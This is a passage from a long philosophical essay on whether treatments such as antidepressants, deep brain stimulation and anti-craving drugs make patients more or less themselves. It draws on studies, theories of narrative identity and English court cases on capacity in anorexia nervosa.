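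Patients given cognitive therapy also changed more than placebo patients on both traits. After adjustment for depression, the difference in neuroticism was no longer significant, but their greater gain in extraversion remained significant, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's summary *Effects on Personality May Be Mechanism of Antidepressant Effectiveness*. Anyone who calls Tess's new sociability inauthentic because a treatment produced it should therefore say the same of patients who became more outgoing by talking to a therapist. To treat the two differently, a critic needs to argue that how the change happens matters, for example because therapy works through the patient's own reasoning (the same question arises with AI systems that persuade).

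Seven years later, several of the same researchers reanalyzed the data in *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* (Schalet, Tang and colleagues, 2016). The trial's depression scale gives a lot of space to bodily symptoms such as poor sleep and weight loss, so adjusting for it might not fully adjust for mood. The new analysis adjusted instead for the psychological symptoms on three scales of depression and anxiety, using the 131 paroxetine and placebo patients with complete records. Paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than placebo did. This answers one objection to the original analysis, but it isn't a replication, because the patients were the same.

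The best test of cosmetic psychopharmacology would use people who are not depressed. In *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) gave the SSRI escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks to 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with a history of depression. The drug had no significant effect on neuroticism or extraversion. Agreeableness rose slightly, but the rise was not significant after correction for the number of traits tested. The dose was modest and the trial lasted half as long as the comparison of paroxetine with placebo, so a smaller or slower effect is still possible. Knorr and colleagues also cite a small trial in which healthy volunteers on paroxetine reported fewer negative feelings and became more sociable.

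Paroxetine therefore probably changes how depressed people describe their personality more than their improved mood can explain, though this conclusion depends largely on one trial. The evidence that an SSRI can do the same for a healthy person who wants to be bolder is much weaker. All these results come from self-report questionnaires, and a lower neuroticism score can't show whether someone has become calmer or just more emotionally numb.

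### Emotional blunting

Many people on antidepressants describe numbness, which psychiatrists call emotional blunting, a reduced intensity of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, puts most estimates of its frequency between about 40 and just over 60 per cent of patients. *Apathy associated with antidepressant drugs*, a review of 50 articles, gives figures for SSRIs ranging from 20 to 92 per cent. Researchers have used different definitions and questionnaires, and people with a complaint may be more likely to answer a survey about their medication.

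Some of the numbness may also come from depression that the drug has not fully relieved. Among the 669 patients studied in *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder*, those with more severe depressive symptoms were more likely to report blunting. But De las Cuevas notes that blunting often appears after a patient starts a drug or raises the dose, can ease when the dose is lowered, and affects people whose depression has otherwise lifted. A doctor who mistakes it for remaining depression may raise the dose and make the blunting worse.

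Experiments on healthy volunteers support the idea that the drugs contribute to emotional blunting. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave 66 people escitalopram or a placebo for at least three weeks. In a game where choices sometimes earned a reward, people on the drug were less likely to repeat a choice that had just earned one. Langley and colleagues suggest that patients may experience this weaker response to reward as blunting. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, volunteers on the same drug learned less from punishment, which would fit a dulling of bad experiences as well as good ones.

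Patients differ widely in how they judge blunting. In the New Zealand survey, Gibson and colleagues classed 54 per cent of the comments as positive, 16 per cent as negative and 28 per cent as mixed. Some respondents called the drugs life-savers. Others felt "like a zombie", or calmer but less like themselves. De las Cuevas notes that about 60 per cent of people in the survey reported blunting, so some must have felt blunted and still been glad of the drug. He adds that the same patient may welcome blunting during a crisis, when her feelings are unbearable, and resent it a year later.

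For *I want to live life, not just be in it!* (2025), Kvaløy, Synnes and Austad interviewed 15 people in Norway who had chosen to gradually reduce their psychiatric medication with professional help. Most had taken antipsychotics or mood stabilisers and only a few had taken antidepressants, so the interviews are better evidence about how people think of medication and the self than about SSRIs. Many participants were looking for what Kvaløy and colleagues call a true self. One man described his medication as "a pressure cap holding down who I really am". A mother had no feelings for her children or her partner while on medication, although she knew that she loved them.

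After adjusting the dose or switching drugs, some participants came to feel that their medicated self was the most real one, because the drugs controlled symptoms they did not regard as part of themselves. One would expect this group to blame the drugs, since they had sought out a programme for reducing medication. Eleven of the 15 were still taking some medication when the researchers spoke to them.

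### A theory for both kinds of patient

A good theory should allow Tess to be right that she was more herself on a drug and Hannah to be right that she was less herself. If the self is something hidden that people discover, a drug must have uncovered it in Tess and covered it up in Hannah, and there is no way to check either claim. The view that people create themselves does better, since Tess endorsed the change and Hannah rejected it, but it leaves out their reasons. Hannah rejected the numbness because she already loved her children and could tell that something was missing.

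Coherence with values over time best explains both cases. Prozac gave Tess the energy and ease to pursue things she probably valued all along. Hannah kept her values but lost the feelings that went with them. Strictly applied, Pugh and colleagues' account implies that her true self was intact, because it defines the true self by values and rational beliefs and leaves out feelings. But she had become less able to live by it. The same degree of numbness might help a father whose panic attacks had kept him away from his children, so we can't infer from the number of emotionally blunted patients how many are inauthentic.

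This explanation is weakest when a drug changes the values themselves, because the new values may cohere with each other as well as the old ones did. Asking the patient both on and off the drug helps, but the two answers may differ, and then someone has to decide which counts for more. Coherence also doesn't settle the case of Elliott's accountant. His unease conflicts with values he has lived by for twenty years, yet he may be right to feel it. He needs to know whether his life is a good one, which no theory of authenticity can determine.

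## Is a changed patient still living the same life story?

Many philosophers who write about DBS ask whether a change fits into the life the patient was already living, which is a question about her narrative identity. This is broader than asking whether a new desire fits her long-held values.

### Why philosophers turned to narrative identity

Some patients call DBS "a second birth", according to *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?*. Few philosophers conclude that a different person has replaced the patient. The philosopher Françoise Baylis points to how we treat people whose character changes. We must still keep a promise to a kind man if he becomes unkind, and a murderer who becomes a pacifist in prison must still serve his sentence. In the same way, Joan is still responsible for her cruise booking and can't claim that a different woman made it.

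There is little reason to count a patient as two people, even when he describes himself that way. A man with OCD, known in the literature as Mr B., developed a passion for Johnny Cash's late recordings while receiving stimulation and lost interest when the device was off. He called himself "Mr B. II" in the first state and "Mr B. I" in the second, but the same man was responsible for paying for the records whichever state he was in.

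Numerical identity is also all or nothing, whereas patients often feel partly changed. In *Is That the Same Person?*, Jecker and Ko prefer a narrative analysis of neurosurgery cases for this reason, and because it addresses what matters to patients in their ordinary lives.

### Schechtman's account

The American philosopher Marya Schechtman starts by asking which actions, experiences, beliefs, values and traits make someone the person she is. She calls this the characterisation question, and answers that people make these things their own by including them in an autobiographical story. *Losing Meaning* describes this story as an internalised, evolving account of a person's life from her own perspective, which reflects her character, goals and values.

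On this view, Joan's thrift belongs to her because of the part it plays in her story. She might trace it to a childhood in which her parents couldn't pay their bills, and it explains why she saves for her grandchildren. Schechtman sets two conditions on such stories. Joan must be able to explain why she acts and feels as she does (the articulation constraint), and her story must fit the basic facts about the world, though it may contain small mistakes (the reality constraint).

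Schechtman is more concerned with how DBS changes people than with how much it changes them, since a life story can include very large changes. *Memory-Modulation*, which applies her ideas to editing memories, contrasts changing because of what one has seen, learned or thought about with changing through a direct effect on the brain.

Schechtman imagines a Mr Garrison, a shy 61-year-old Republican devoted to his job. After DBS for Parkinson's disease he becomes outgoing, joins the Democrats and leaves work to campaign for good causes. He might explain the change in two ways, and each fails one of the constraints. If he says he has grown as a person, he gets the facts wrong, because stimulation gave him his new interests. If he says stimulation did it, he names a cause but still can't show how his new life follows from his earlier plans and beliefs.

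In a 2010 paper, Schechtman discussed people whose depression lifted suddenly with DBS, in some cases during the operation. Such a change can cut short the story of a depressed person and start the story of a happy one. The patient may much prefer the second story but not know how to continue it. Schechtman did not extend this explanation to Parkinson's patients who struggled over a longer period after surgery, because she doubted their difficulties had a single cause.

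In *Adolescent OCD Patient and Caregiver Perspectives on Identity, Authenticity, and Normalcy*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2024) describe a real patient who felt lost after a welcome change. Mr A had been too ill with OCD to live alone. Eight months after DBS, his score on a standard symptom scale had fallen from 30 to 6, below the level of clinical illness. He had hoped to go to college and start dating, and soon he could do far more. But his OCD had always determined how he responded to things, and now, he said, "when a situation comes up, I don't know how to react". Psychologists call this difficulty the burden of normality.

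Baylis thinks Schechtman is too hard on Mr Garrison and that he can include the operation in his story. He was ill and apathetic, he agreed to have electrodes implanted, and with his energy back he found that he cared about other things. She adds that few people would see a threat to identity if the same device had relieved severe depression. Her reply works well for his new energy but less well for his politics, since consenting to treatment for a tremor doesn't explain why he now thinks the Democrats are right. Until he finds reasons for that, as converts often do after the event, part of his story is missing.

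### Identity as something people negotiate

Baylis accepts that identity takes the form of a story, but she thinks everyone writes it with other people. A person presents a version of herself, others accept or resist it, and she revises it in response. Her identity is the version that temporarily balances how she sees herself with how others see her. Others must accept that version at least minimally, but they don't have to agree with all of it.

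Other people can therefore damage someone's identity, and Baylis thinks prejudice against disabled people is a greater threat than DBS. She discusses the German sociologist Helmut Dubiel, who wrote a memoir about living with Parkinson's disease and an implant. He became estranged from his research institute after his diagnosis and lost his post there three years later, long before the operation. DBS then removed his tremor but left his speech faint and slurred. He could speak clearly when the amplitude was low, but he could hardly move and became depressed. Raising it let him walk, but then nobody could hear him. Dubiel named his speech as the worst side effect, while Baylis thinks the worst was his alienation from other people.

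She makes an exception for stimulation that undermines agency, the ability to act on one's own intentions and beliefs. If stimulation drives a man to spend his days at slot machines, he no longer contributes much to his own story.

*What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020) argues that Baylis leaves out influences that fall between direct effects of the current and ordinary upheavals such as marriage or divorce. People also understand themselves through stories about the groups they belong to. People with brain implants have few such stories, compared with the hundreds of memoirs by people with serious illnesses that someone with cancer can read. A patient with an implant may therefore find it hard to say what has happened to her, even if the device is working properly and everyone treats her well. Meeting other patients might help her more than adjusting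 the device's settings.

Goering, Brown and Klein (2021), in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, give agency a larger role, arguing that identity, authenticity and autonomy all depend on it. In their relational view, other people can help a patient exercise agency. If she can't tell whether a feeling is her own, her family may remember whether she used to have such feelings, and her clinician may know whether it began after a change in the stimulation current.

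This is close to relational autonomy, the view that the capacity to govern oneself depends on relationships with others and is partly made up of them. Davis (2023), in *Aspiring to Autonomy*, thinks its supporters still pay too much attention to what a person prefers at a given moment. He studied people who had received DBS for depression and concluded that autonomy develops over time, as patients learn to respond to the world and to other people again. After a year, one patient, whom he calls Susan, started to say that she had her life back, then corrected herself: "I don't know that I had it before."

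### Joan and her husband

Suppose Joan loves being talkative and going dancing, and her husband hates both. He married a quiet woman and wants the neurologist to lower the current.

Schechtman would want to know whether Joan can account for the change. She might say that she danced until she was thirty, that work and then illness stopped her, and that the operation gave her back the nerve to dance. If her old friends confirm this, her story satisfies both constraints, even though her husband dislikes it. But she can't say why she booked the cruise without looking at the price, so her spending does not yet fit the story.

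On Baylis's view, the couple haven't reached a balance. Joan presents herself as a woman who has recovered her courage, but her husband sees the change as a side effect. She could revise her story, he could come to accept it, or she could spend more time with people from the dance hall who already accept it. His resistance may also harm her. If he answers every disagreement with "that's the electrodes talking", she will find it hard to be anyone except a patient.

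Goering and colleagues' approach would give him a more useful role, in which he could tell Joan and the neurologist what he has seen, and when, without declaring who she really is. Joan would have reason to doubt her burst of high spirits if her chatter became frantic two days after the amplitude went up, but reason to trust it if she had chattered in the same way on their honeymoon.

### Where the accounts run into trouble

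A life story can be coherent and still be false. De Haan and colleagues object that Schechtman's constraints are too liberal, because conflicting stories can fit the same observable facts. One patient may call her new temper a side effect of stimulation, and another may say that OCD had always suppressed hers. Schechtman can reply that a patient has to revise her story when new facts contradict it, for example if the temper disappears at another stimulation setting. But often no such fact is available, and then both stories satisfy her constraints. This is acceptable for describing how a patient understands herself, but not if her doctor needs to know what caused the change.

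A worse problem arises if stimulation works without the patient noticing. The current could make Joan reckless while she sincerely explains each purchase as a treat she has earned. Her explanations would satisfy her, and perhaps a doctor who saw her for half an hour. Bhargava and Doshi described a 58-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who, after DBS, developed sexual urges she couldn't control and demanded sex from male relatives. Whenever doctors evaluated her, she seemed mature and showed no sign of this. The behaviour continued for five years, until an antipsychotic controlled it.

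Defenders of narrative identity can fairly say that everyone's moods have causes they don't know about, such as poor sleep or an underactive thyroid, and that this doesn't make all self-explanation worthless. But a patient who lacks the facts to correct her story needs someone else to supply them, which is a good argument for the relational accounts.

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that he has no sense of his life as a narrative and that this does him no harm. Schechtman replies that people don't need to narrate their whole lives, only to explain parts of them when needed, which Strawson could presumably do. But this reply makes her theory less distinctive, because explaining why one did something is close to having reasons for it. Patients with depression do seem to think partly in narrative terms. *Using Patient Perspectives to Analyze the Ethical Implications of Identity* (Fong,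 2019) found five themes in interviews with people receiving DBS, including the development of a narrative and relationships with others.

The relational accounts also have a difficulty, because relatives have their own interests. Joan's husband may miss having someone at home in the evenings. A wife who has cared for her husband for ten years may struggle to adjust when he no longer needs a carer. Relatives can also overestimate what the device can do. In a focus group Klein and colleagues held with people who had implants, one participant said that the family's answer to everything was "Go get your settings adjusted!"

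Baylis doesn't give relatives a veto. When others force someone to live within their idea of her, Baylis calls the result oppression, even if it has become the person's identity. So Joan's identity depends partly on her husband, but whether he is treating her fairly is a separate moral question. Clinicians should treat relatives as witnesses. A husband can usually report reliably that his wife has started going out every night, but he is a poor judge of whether she should. It also helps to ask more than one person, and to ask before the operation, when there is no change yet to defend or complain about.

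### What prospective patients expect

Philosophers have mostly debated these accounts without asking the people concerned. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviews 77 publications from a ten-year period, of which 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews and similar texts, and only 10 were interview studies.

Smith and colleagues interviewed American adolescents with severe OCD and their caregivers, and analysed the answers of 19 patients and 21 caregivers. None of the adolescents could have had deep brain stimulation yet, because in the United States only adults can receive it for OCD.

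| What they expected from DBS | Patients (of 19) | Caregivers (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| An effect on identity | 19 | 11 |
| A good effect on identity | 11 | 6 |
| An effect on authenticity | 14 | 9 |
| Worry about harm to authenticity | 12 | 6 |
| Isolation or stigma | 10 | 3 |

The unanimous answer about identity is weaker evidence than it looks. The interviewers told participants that adolescence is a key period for forming an identity before asking whether DBS would affect theirs, so few were likely to say no. The participants' reasons are more informative. Many hoped to find out who they were without OCD. Those who worried about authenticity mostly feared that their emotions would not feel like their own, or that they would feel controlled. Adults who have had DBS for OCD report this less often than the adolescents' fears would suggest, since most people in the Amsterdam interviews felt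 more like themselves.

Nine of the adolescents worried that DBS might cure them instantly and deprive them of the work of recovering through therapy, a concern no caregiver mentioned. One expected to look back on their former self as weak. Smith and colleagues answer that doctors use DBS for OCD only after other treatments, including therapy, have failed, so a candidate would already have done much of that work. The adolescents were also too optimistic about the operation, which doesn't help everyone. Still, their worry is about the story they would later be able to tell, and a surgeon who relied on caregivers to say what mattered to the patient would have missed it.

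Two patients saw OCD or disability as part of who someone is, and one of them said, "I wouldn't be myself without OCD." The interviewers hadn't asked about this, so other patients may have felt the same.

According to *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation*, Maier and colleagues found that patients who had unrealistic hopes for DBS, or who were more depressed or apathetic before surgery, were more likely to report a bad outcome.

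### What narrative theory adds to asking the patient

If the neurologist asks Joan whether she feels like herself, she will say yes, and the conversation may end there. Using narrative theory, the neurologist could ask better questions, such as how she came to want what she wants now, and what she hoped for and feared before the operation. Her answers would separate the dancing, which she can explain, from the spending, which she can't. They might also show that she needs help adjusting to her new life more than she needs a lower current. Mr A recommended such support for future patients, both before and after surgery.

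The relational accounts add a reason to ask her husband too, because he may have noticed something that she can't. Neither kind of account entitles the neurologist to overrule Joan because she tells a poor story. Many people without an implant couldn't explain why they took up dancing, and a manic patient may explain herself fluently. If Joan and her husband both tell coherent stories that fit the known facts, the neurologist will have to look beyond those stories and consider what Joan has long valued and her capacity to make the decision.

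## Do values that come with an illness count as the patient's own?

Joan's neurologist can ask what she valued before her operation, but a woman of thirty who has had anorexia nervosa since she was thirteen has no adult values from before her illness. People with anorexia starve themselves and take other extreme measures to lose weight, and some die. Some refuse food because being thin matters more to them than staying alive, and they can explain this calmly and clearly. If the illness produced that preference, doctors have to decide whether it counts as the patient's own.

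### Why anorexia can feel like part of the self

Psychiatrists call a symptom ego-syntonic if the patient identifies with it, and ego-dystonic if she experiences it as unwanted and alien. A man with OCD who washes his hands forty times a day usually wishes he could stop, whereas many people with anorexia want to lose more weight. In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) similarly contrast anorexia with addiction. An addict who no longer enjoys a drug rarely has another reason to value taking it. A woman with anorexia may get no pleasure from dieting either, but she often sees it as a means to something she values, so the lack of pleasure may not trouble her.

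The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan, with Tony Hope and Anne Stewart, began publishing interviews with patients with anorexia nervosa in 2003. In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) discuss what the interviews imply for treatment. They had interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. Each patient also took the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview that measures understanding, reasoning, appreciation (recognising that the information applies to oneself) and the ability to express a choice. The test gives a separate score for each ability and has no overall pass mark.

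Patients could do well on the test even when interviews showed that they had trouble with concentration, beliefs and thinking. Vollmann (2006), in *But I Don't Feel It*, finds this striking because the same test had classified more patients with dementia, depression and schizophrenia as impaired than doctors had. The patients' scores also had no visible relation to how severe their symptoms were, though ten people are too few for a statistical analysis.

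One participant said that if her anorexia magically disappeared, "My personality would be different." She said she couldn't accept an imaginary magic wand that would remove it, "Because it was my identity."

Not every patient feels this way, and those who do may not always. In the interviews for *Externalizing your eating disorder*, some patients were completely absorbed by anorexia, and others saw it as separate from themselves. Many remembered moving from the first view to the second. Starvation may help keep patients absorbed, since eating less temporarily calms their anxiety and eating more heightens it.

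### The argument from pathological values

Tan and her colleagues call the supreme importance of thinness a "pathological value", a value that comes from a mental disorder. Suppose a patient understands that she may die and reasons consistently, but refuses food because her illness makes her rank thinness above survival. That ranking closely matches the diagnostic criteria for anorexia, and patients' values about life and death tend to change when they recover. Tan and her colleagues conclude that the value is not authentically hers, and that a refusal based on it may not be competent even if she does well on the standard test.

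In the British survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 per cent of psychiatrists agreed that a fictional patient's anorexia "almost certainly compromised" her competence to refuse treatment, although she understood the risks. In a later survey of physicians, *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, the share who thought patients with anorexia lacked capacity was lower, at 23 per cent in Japan, 32 per cent in the UK and 35 per cent in the US. The surveys used different questions, but respondents in both disagreed enough that whether a patient's refusal is respected could depend on who assesses her.

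The philosopher Jillian Craigie thinks the argument begs the question, and Maslen and colleagues endorse her objection. Psychiatrists put the overvaluing of thinness into the definition of anorexia because they already considered it pathological, so its presence in the definition can't show that it is pathological. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* describes a similar complaint about assessments, that clinicians presume from the diagnosis that a patient lacks capacity and don't engage with the patient's reasons.

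Tan's side can reply with evidence that doesn't depend on the diagnostic definition. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. Several of them distinguished the person from the illness themselves, saying that a patient who accepts a high risk of death is usually not expressing her true or fixed view.

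This reply works for a patient whose values changed recently or vary from week to week. It is weaker for one who has held the same values for twenty years, because the study's participants were 18 on average and almost all were in treatment. An illness can also cause a value that is still the patient's own. If a heart attack leads a man to religion, few people would say his faith isn't his own.

Letting doctors set aside values because of their content also puts people with unusual values at risk. A doctor might set aside a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood, for example. According to *The ability to value*, judging capacity this way violates value neutrality, the principle that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. Tan's defenders can answer that they would set aside only values produced by a mental disorder, which the Witness doesn't have. But this protects people only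 if psychiatrists are right about what counts as a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973, so a psychiatrist before then could have used the same argument to dismiss a gay man's love for his partner as a pathological value.

Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, who devised the MacCAT-T capacity assessment, thought its standard of appreciation could handle patients with anorexia. *First, do no harm*, a critique of "terminal anorexia", points out that some patients can list every risk and still not believe that the risks apply to them. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, quotes a patient who thought only really thin people died of anorexia: "I'm fat, so it won't happen to me." Her false belief puts her capacity in doubt, so no one has to judge her values. English law has no separate test of appreciation, but an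 assessor could reach the same result by finding that she can't use or weigh the information.

A larger study supports Grisso and Appelbaum. Elzakkers and colleagues assessed 70 women with anorexia, who had been ill for 8.6 years on average. Clinicians judged that 24 had diminished capacity, and the MacCAT-T indicated it in 25, according to *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*. The test can therefore detect impaired capacity in anorexia, though the similar totals don't prove that both methods identified the same women. Younger patients may have their own difficulties, since teenagers with anorexia in a Toronto study reasoned less well about consequences than other teenagers, according to Eating Disorders Review (2012).

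Some patients with anorexia know that they are dangerously thin and believe that they will probably die, but still say that thinness matters more to them than survival. These patients appreciate their situation, so an assessor who says that one of them gives survival too little weight is judging her values, even if the assessor calls it a failure of appreciation.

Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, offer better grounds for doubting capacity. They argue that anorexia can weaken a patient's control over her actions, let anxiety dominate her beliefs, and make her preferences unstable, so it is hard to say which are authentic. In their interviews, some patients had accepted treatment knowing that it meant larger meals, but could not eat when the food was in front of them. Anxiety could also make a patient believe she was fat and discount objective evidence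 of her low weight. She might then give a doctor reasons for refusing food that were not her real ones.

An assessor can look for impaired appreciation, anxiety and loss of control without deciding whether thinness is worth dying for. These probably account for most of the refusals that worry doctors. When none of them explains a refusal, the argument from pathological values rests only on the content of the value, and the objections to it are strongest in those cases.

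Pugh and colleagues accept that someone who has been ill for many years may have built a coherent character around being thin, in which case the value can be authentically hers. Her saying so is not enough to establish this, and a doctor would have to explore why she wants to be thin and how that fits with her other values and beliefs. Pugh and colleagues admit that their theory has no easy answer for a patient with two coherent sets of values, one centred on thinness and one on recovery, because anything she could use to choose between them belongs to one of the two.

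### How English courts have decided

Judges in England have tended to rely on loss of control rather than on pathological values. *Problems of Control* traces this back to *Re W*, a 1992 case about a sixteen-year-old girl, in which the court described anorexia as an addictive illness that "creates a compulsion to refuse treatment". The official code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act also focuses on loss of control, advising that a person with anorexia may understand the consequences of not eating but be unable to resist the compulsion.

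The leading case is *A Local Authority v E* (2012). E was a 32-year-old former medical student who had almost stopped eating and was receiving palliative care. Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that she lacked capacity because her obsessive fear of weight gain "overpowers all other thoughts". He authorised doctors to feed her by force, although her parents supported her refusal. He acknowledged that someone with severe anorexia may be in a "Catch 22", because by deciding not to eat she proves that she lacks the capacity to decide.

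Other judges also found that a patient lacked capacity, but did not order force-feeding. In *The NHS Trust v L*, later in 2012, Mrs Justice Eleanor King held that L lacked capacity to decide about food, but ruled against force-feeding because L was so frail that it would probably have killed her. In 2014 Mr Justice Cobb found that Ms X, who had anorexia and alcohol dependence, lacked capacity to decide about treatment for anorexia but had capacity to decide whether to drink. He did not order treatment for either condition.

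The same patient can receive opposite rulings. In 2023 the court decided that doctors should not treat a young woman known as Patricia against her wishes. Her family asked the court to reconsider, and in *Patricia's Father v Patricia* (2025) Mrs Justice Arbuthnot lifted the restriction and allowed doctors to feed her without her agreement.

So the judges disagreed about the patients' best interests, and hardly at all about capacity. When someone lacks capacity, the Act requires the judge to consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values when deciding her best interests. A patient's dread of weight gain can therefore be a reason to find that she lacks capacity, and then a reason not to treat her against her will.

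This makes the Catch 22 less severe but doesn't remove it. An observer at a more recent hearing, about a woman known as Pam, noticed that the psychiatrists struggled to show why she lacked capacity, while Pam put her own case eloquently, and wondered whether any patient with anorexia could ever pass. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) answers that anorexia intrudes deeply on thoughts about food and weight but leaves thinking about other matters, such as money, relatively intact. That explains why a court might doubt Pam's capacity only where food is concerned, but not what she could have said about food to convince the court. If nothing she said could have convinced it, the legal presumption that she has capacity gives her no protection.

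### The dispute over "terminal anorexia"

In 2022 the American physician Jennifer Gaudiani and her colleagues proposed the label "terminal anorexia nervosa" for some patients who want to stop treatment. *"Terminal anorexia nervosa" may not be terminal* (2024) lists their four criteria:

- a diagnosis of anorexia;
- an age over 30;
- earlier participation in high-quality care;
- a clear and consistent decision by a patient with capacity that more treatment would be futile, knowing that she will die.

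Such a patient could receive palliative care and, where the law allows it, help to end her life. Critics think capacity is much harder to establish than the fourth criterion suggests. They point to ego-syntonic thinking and the effects of malnutrition on the brain, and object that the proposal relies on local psychiatrists who may have no expertise in eating disorders. Defenders of the label reply that clinicians in the Elzakkers study judged 46 of 70 women to have full capacity. They are right that a diagnosis of anorexia doesn't establish incapacity. But those women had an average age of 27 and were not necessarily refusing treatment in order to die, so the study is weak evidence of how often patients who would receive the label have capacity.

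The fourth criterion also combines two questions. A capable patient has the authority to decide against more treatment, but she can be wrong in predicting that it would fail. The 2024 study tested that prediction with data from 782 patients at American treatment centres, 51 of whom met the first three criteria, and concluded that such patients may not be terminal. This is a good reason not to tell a 35-year-old woman that her illness is terminal because of how long she has had it. The study is weaker evidence about patients who refuse all further care, since its participants had entered treatment.

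A doctor could respect a capable patient's refusal without calling the illness "terminal", as doctors already do when a patient with a treatable cancer declines chemotherapy. The label adds a forecast that nobody can yet make reliably, and an undecided patient may take it as a reason to give up.

### When treatment changes what the patient wants

These disputes are about whether to override a patient's wishes, but deep brain stimulation might change the wishes themselves. It remains experimental for anorexia, and the trials have been small. Lipsman and colleagues in Toronto stimulated the subcallosal cingulate in six patients, who on average were 38 years old and had been ill for 18 years. After nine months, three had a higher body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) than their historical baseline.

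In 2017 the Toronto team reported that the average BMI of 16 patients rose from 13.8 to 17.3 after a year of stimulation, still below the healthy minimum of 18.5. Two patients asked the team to remove or switch off the device, for reasons that remained unclear. Neither trial had a control group, so the patients' hopes and the extra care they received may explain part of the gain.

An Oxford group planned to stimulate a different target, the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in both reward and compulsion (Park, Scaife and Aziz, 2018, *Study Protocol*). They chose it partly because stimulating part of it makes rats eat more. Pugh, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Obligation to Prioritize Research Into Deep Brain Stimulation*, prefer this research to operations that permanently destroy brain tissue.

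The choice of target matters ethically as well as medically. Maslen and colleagues distinguish treatments that act on desire, control and emotion, and the same treatment can help one patient govern herself but make it harder for another to do so.

If stimulation makes food more appealing, the new desire supports the decision of a patient with anorexia who wants to live but can't bring herself to eat, while a patient who still puts thinness first would reject it. Some researchers warn that the second patient could gain weight while her distorted body image stays the same, which they call a "psychological hell". As of 2015, Maslen and colleagues knew of no reported case.

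Some experiments suggest that people with anorexia already want food without being aware of it, but don't enjoy it. Stimulation could make them aware of this desire while eating remains unpleasant, rather than simply improving their appetite.

Doctors could treat a compulsion to diet in two ways. They could weaken the drive, which would free a patient who wants to stop but take away something that a committed dieter relies on. Or they could strengthen the patient's ability to resist it. Maslen and colleagues think the second approach could only increase her autonomy, because she would still decide whether to resist. They may be too optimistic about its value as a treatment. They cite a hypothesis that people with anorexia already use a lot of mental control to suppress their hunger, and a patient who still wants to be thin might use any extra control the same way.

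The case that treatment restores a patient's own judgement is strongest when it eases her anxiety. If fear makes her discount her weight, less fear should let her take that evidence seriously while leaving her free to decide what it means for her. Lipsman and colleagues thought their treatment worked this way, and that better mood helped patients benefit from conventional therapy. But the patient who called anorexia her identity might still feel that she had lost part of herself, and Maslen and colleagues want doctors to raise this possibility before she consents.

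None of these treatments aims directly at how much a patient values thinness. One that did would be the most troubling, because it would also change the standard by which she judged the result. Pugh and colleagues make this point about DBS in general. A patient with an unwanted new urge can still weigh it against the treatment's benefits, but a patient with new values will use those values to judge the change. Even if she is sincerely glad afterwards, that may be poor evidence that the change was right for her. Comparing her answers with the stimulator on and off would help, but Maslen and colleagues warn doctors not to assume that the wish to get better is always the real one.

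Consent is difficult even before the operation. Doctors may need a woman with anorexia to decide about brain surgery after a court has found that she can't make decisions about food. She may still be able to decide about surgery, because capacity is specific to each decision, but the same fear of weight gain could affect both decisions. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, the Oxford framework for such research, therefore recommends an independent assessment of capacity with a standard test, followed by a detailed discussion of the patient's motives, hopes and expectations.

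She may also agree to surgery because she expects doctors to force-feed her otherwise, perhaps believing that she can resist any new urge to eat. Maslen and colleagues doubt that consent given under such pressure is valid. Doctors could remove the pressure by promising never to force-feed her, even to save her life, so Maslen and colleagues suggest that DBS might be most ethical where force-feeding is not a possibility. But a patient who then refused surgery as well could starve to death.

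## Does an anti-craving treatment restore or replace a person's will?

Patients with anorexia often defend the desire that endangers them, whereas many addicted people hate their cravings. A drug that weakens a hated craving seems to give patients back control of their lives. But some people like being addicted, and others every morning sincerely want to stop drinking, then just as sincerely want a drink every evening.

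How much self-control a treatment can restore depends on how much the craving took away. *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) describes two opposing views. One is that craving is a compulsion addicts cannot resist, as with the alcoholic quoted by William James who would cross a cannon's line of fire to reach a keg of rum. The other is that addicts choose drugs much as people choose anything else. Holton and Berridge take a middle position, arguing that addictive drugs can make people want them intensely, even when they expect little pleasure, but that the wanting isn't always irresistible.

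### Frankfurt's addicts

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) introduced one of Harry Frankfurt's best-known examples, an unwilling addict who wants the drug and also wants to abstain. As Rostbøll explains, he must desire the drug, or he wouldn't be an addict. He is unwilling because he has a second-order volition, a desire that a particular desire should move him to act. He wants his desire to abstain to guide what he does, but he keeps taking the drug.

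The willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. According to the summary *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever he could to get the craving back if it lost its force. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

Removing the craving gives the unwilling addict the will he wants. For the willing addict, it removes a desire he endorses, so a doctor who did this without his agreement would replace his will. The wanton has no second-order volition for a treatment to restore or override.

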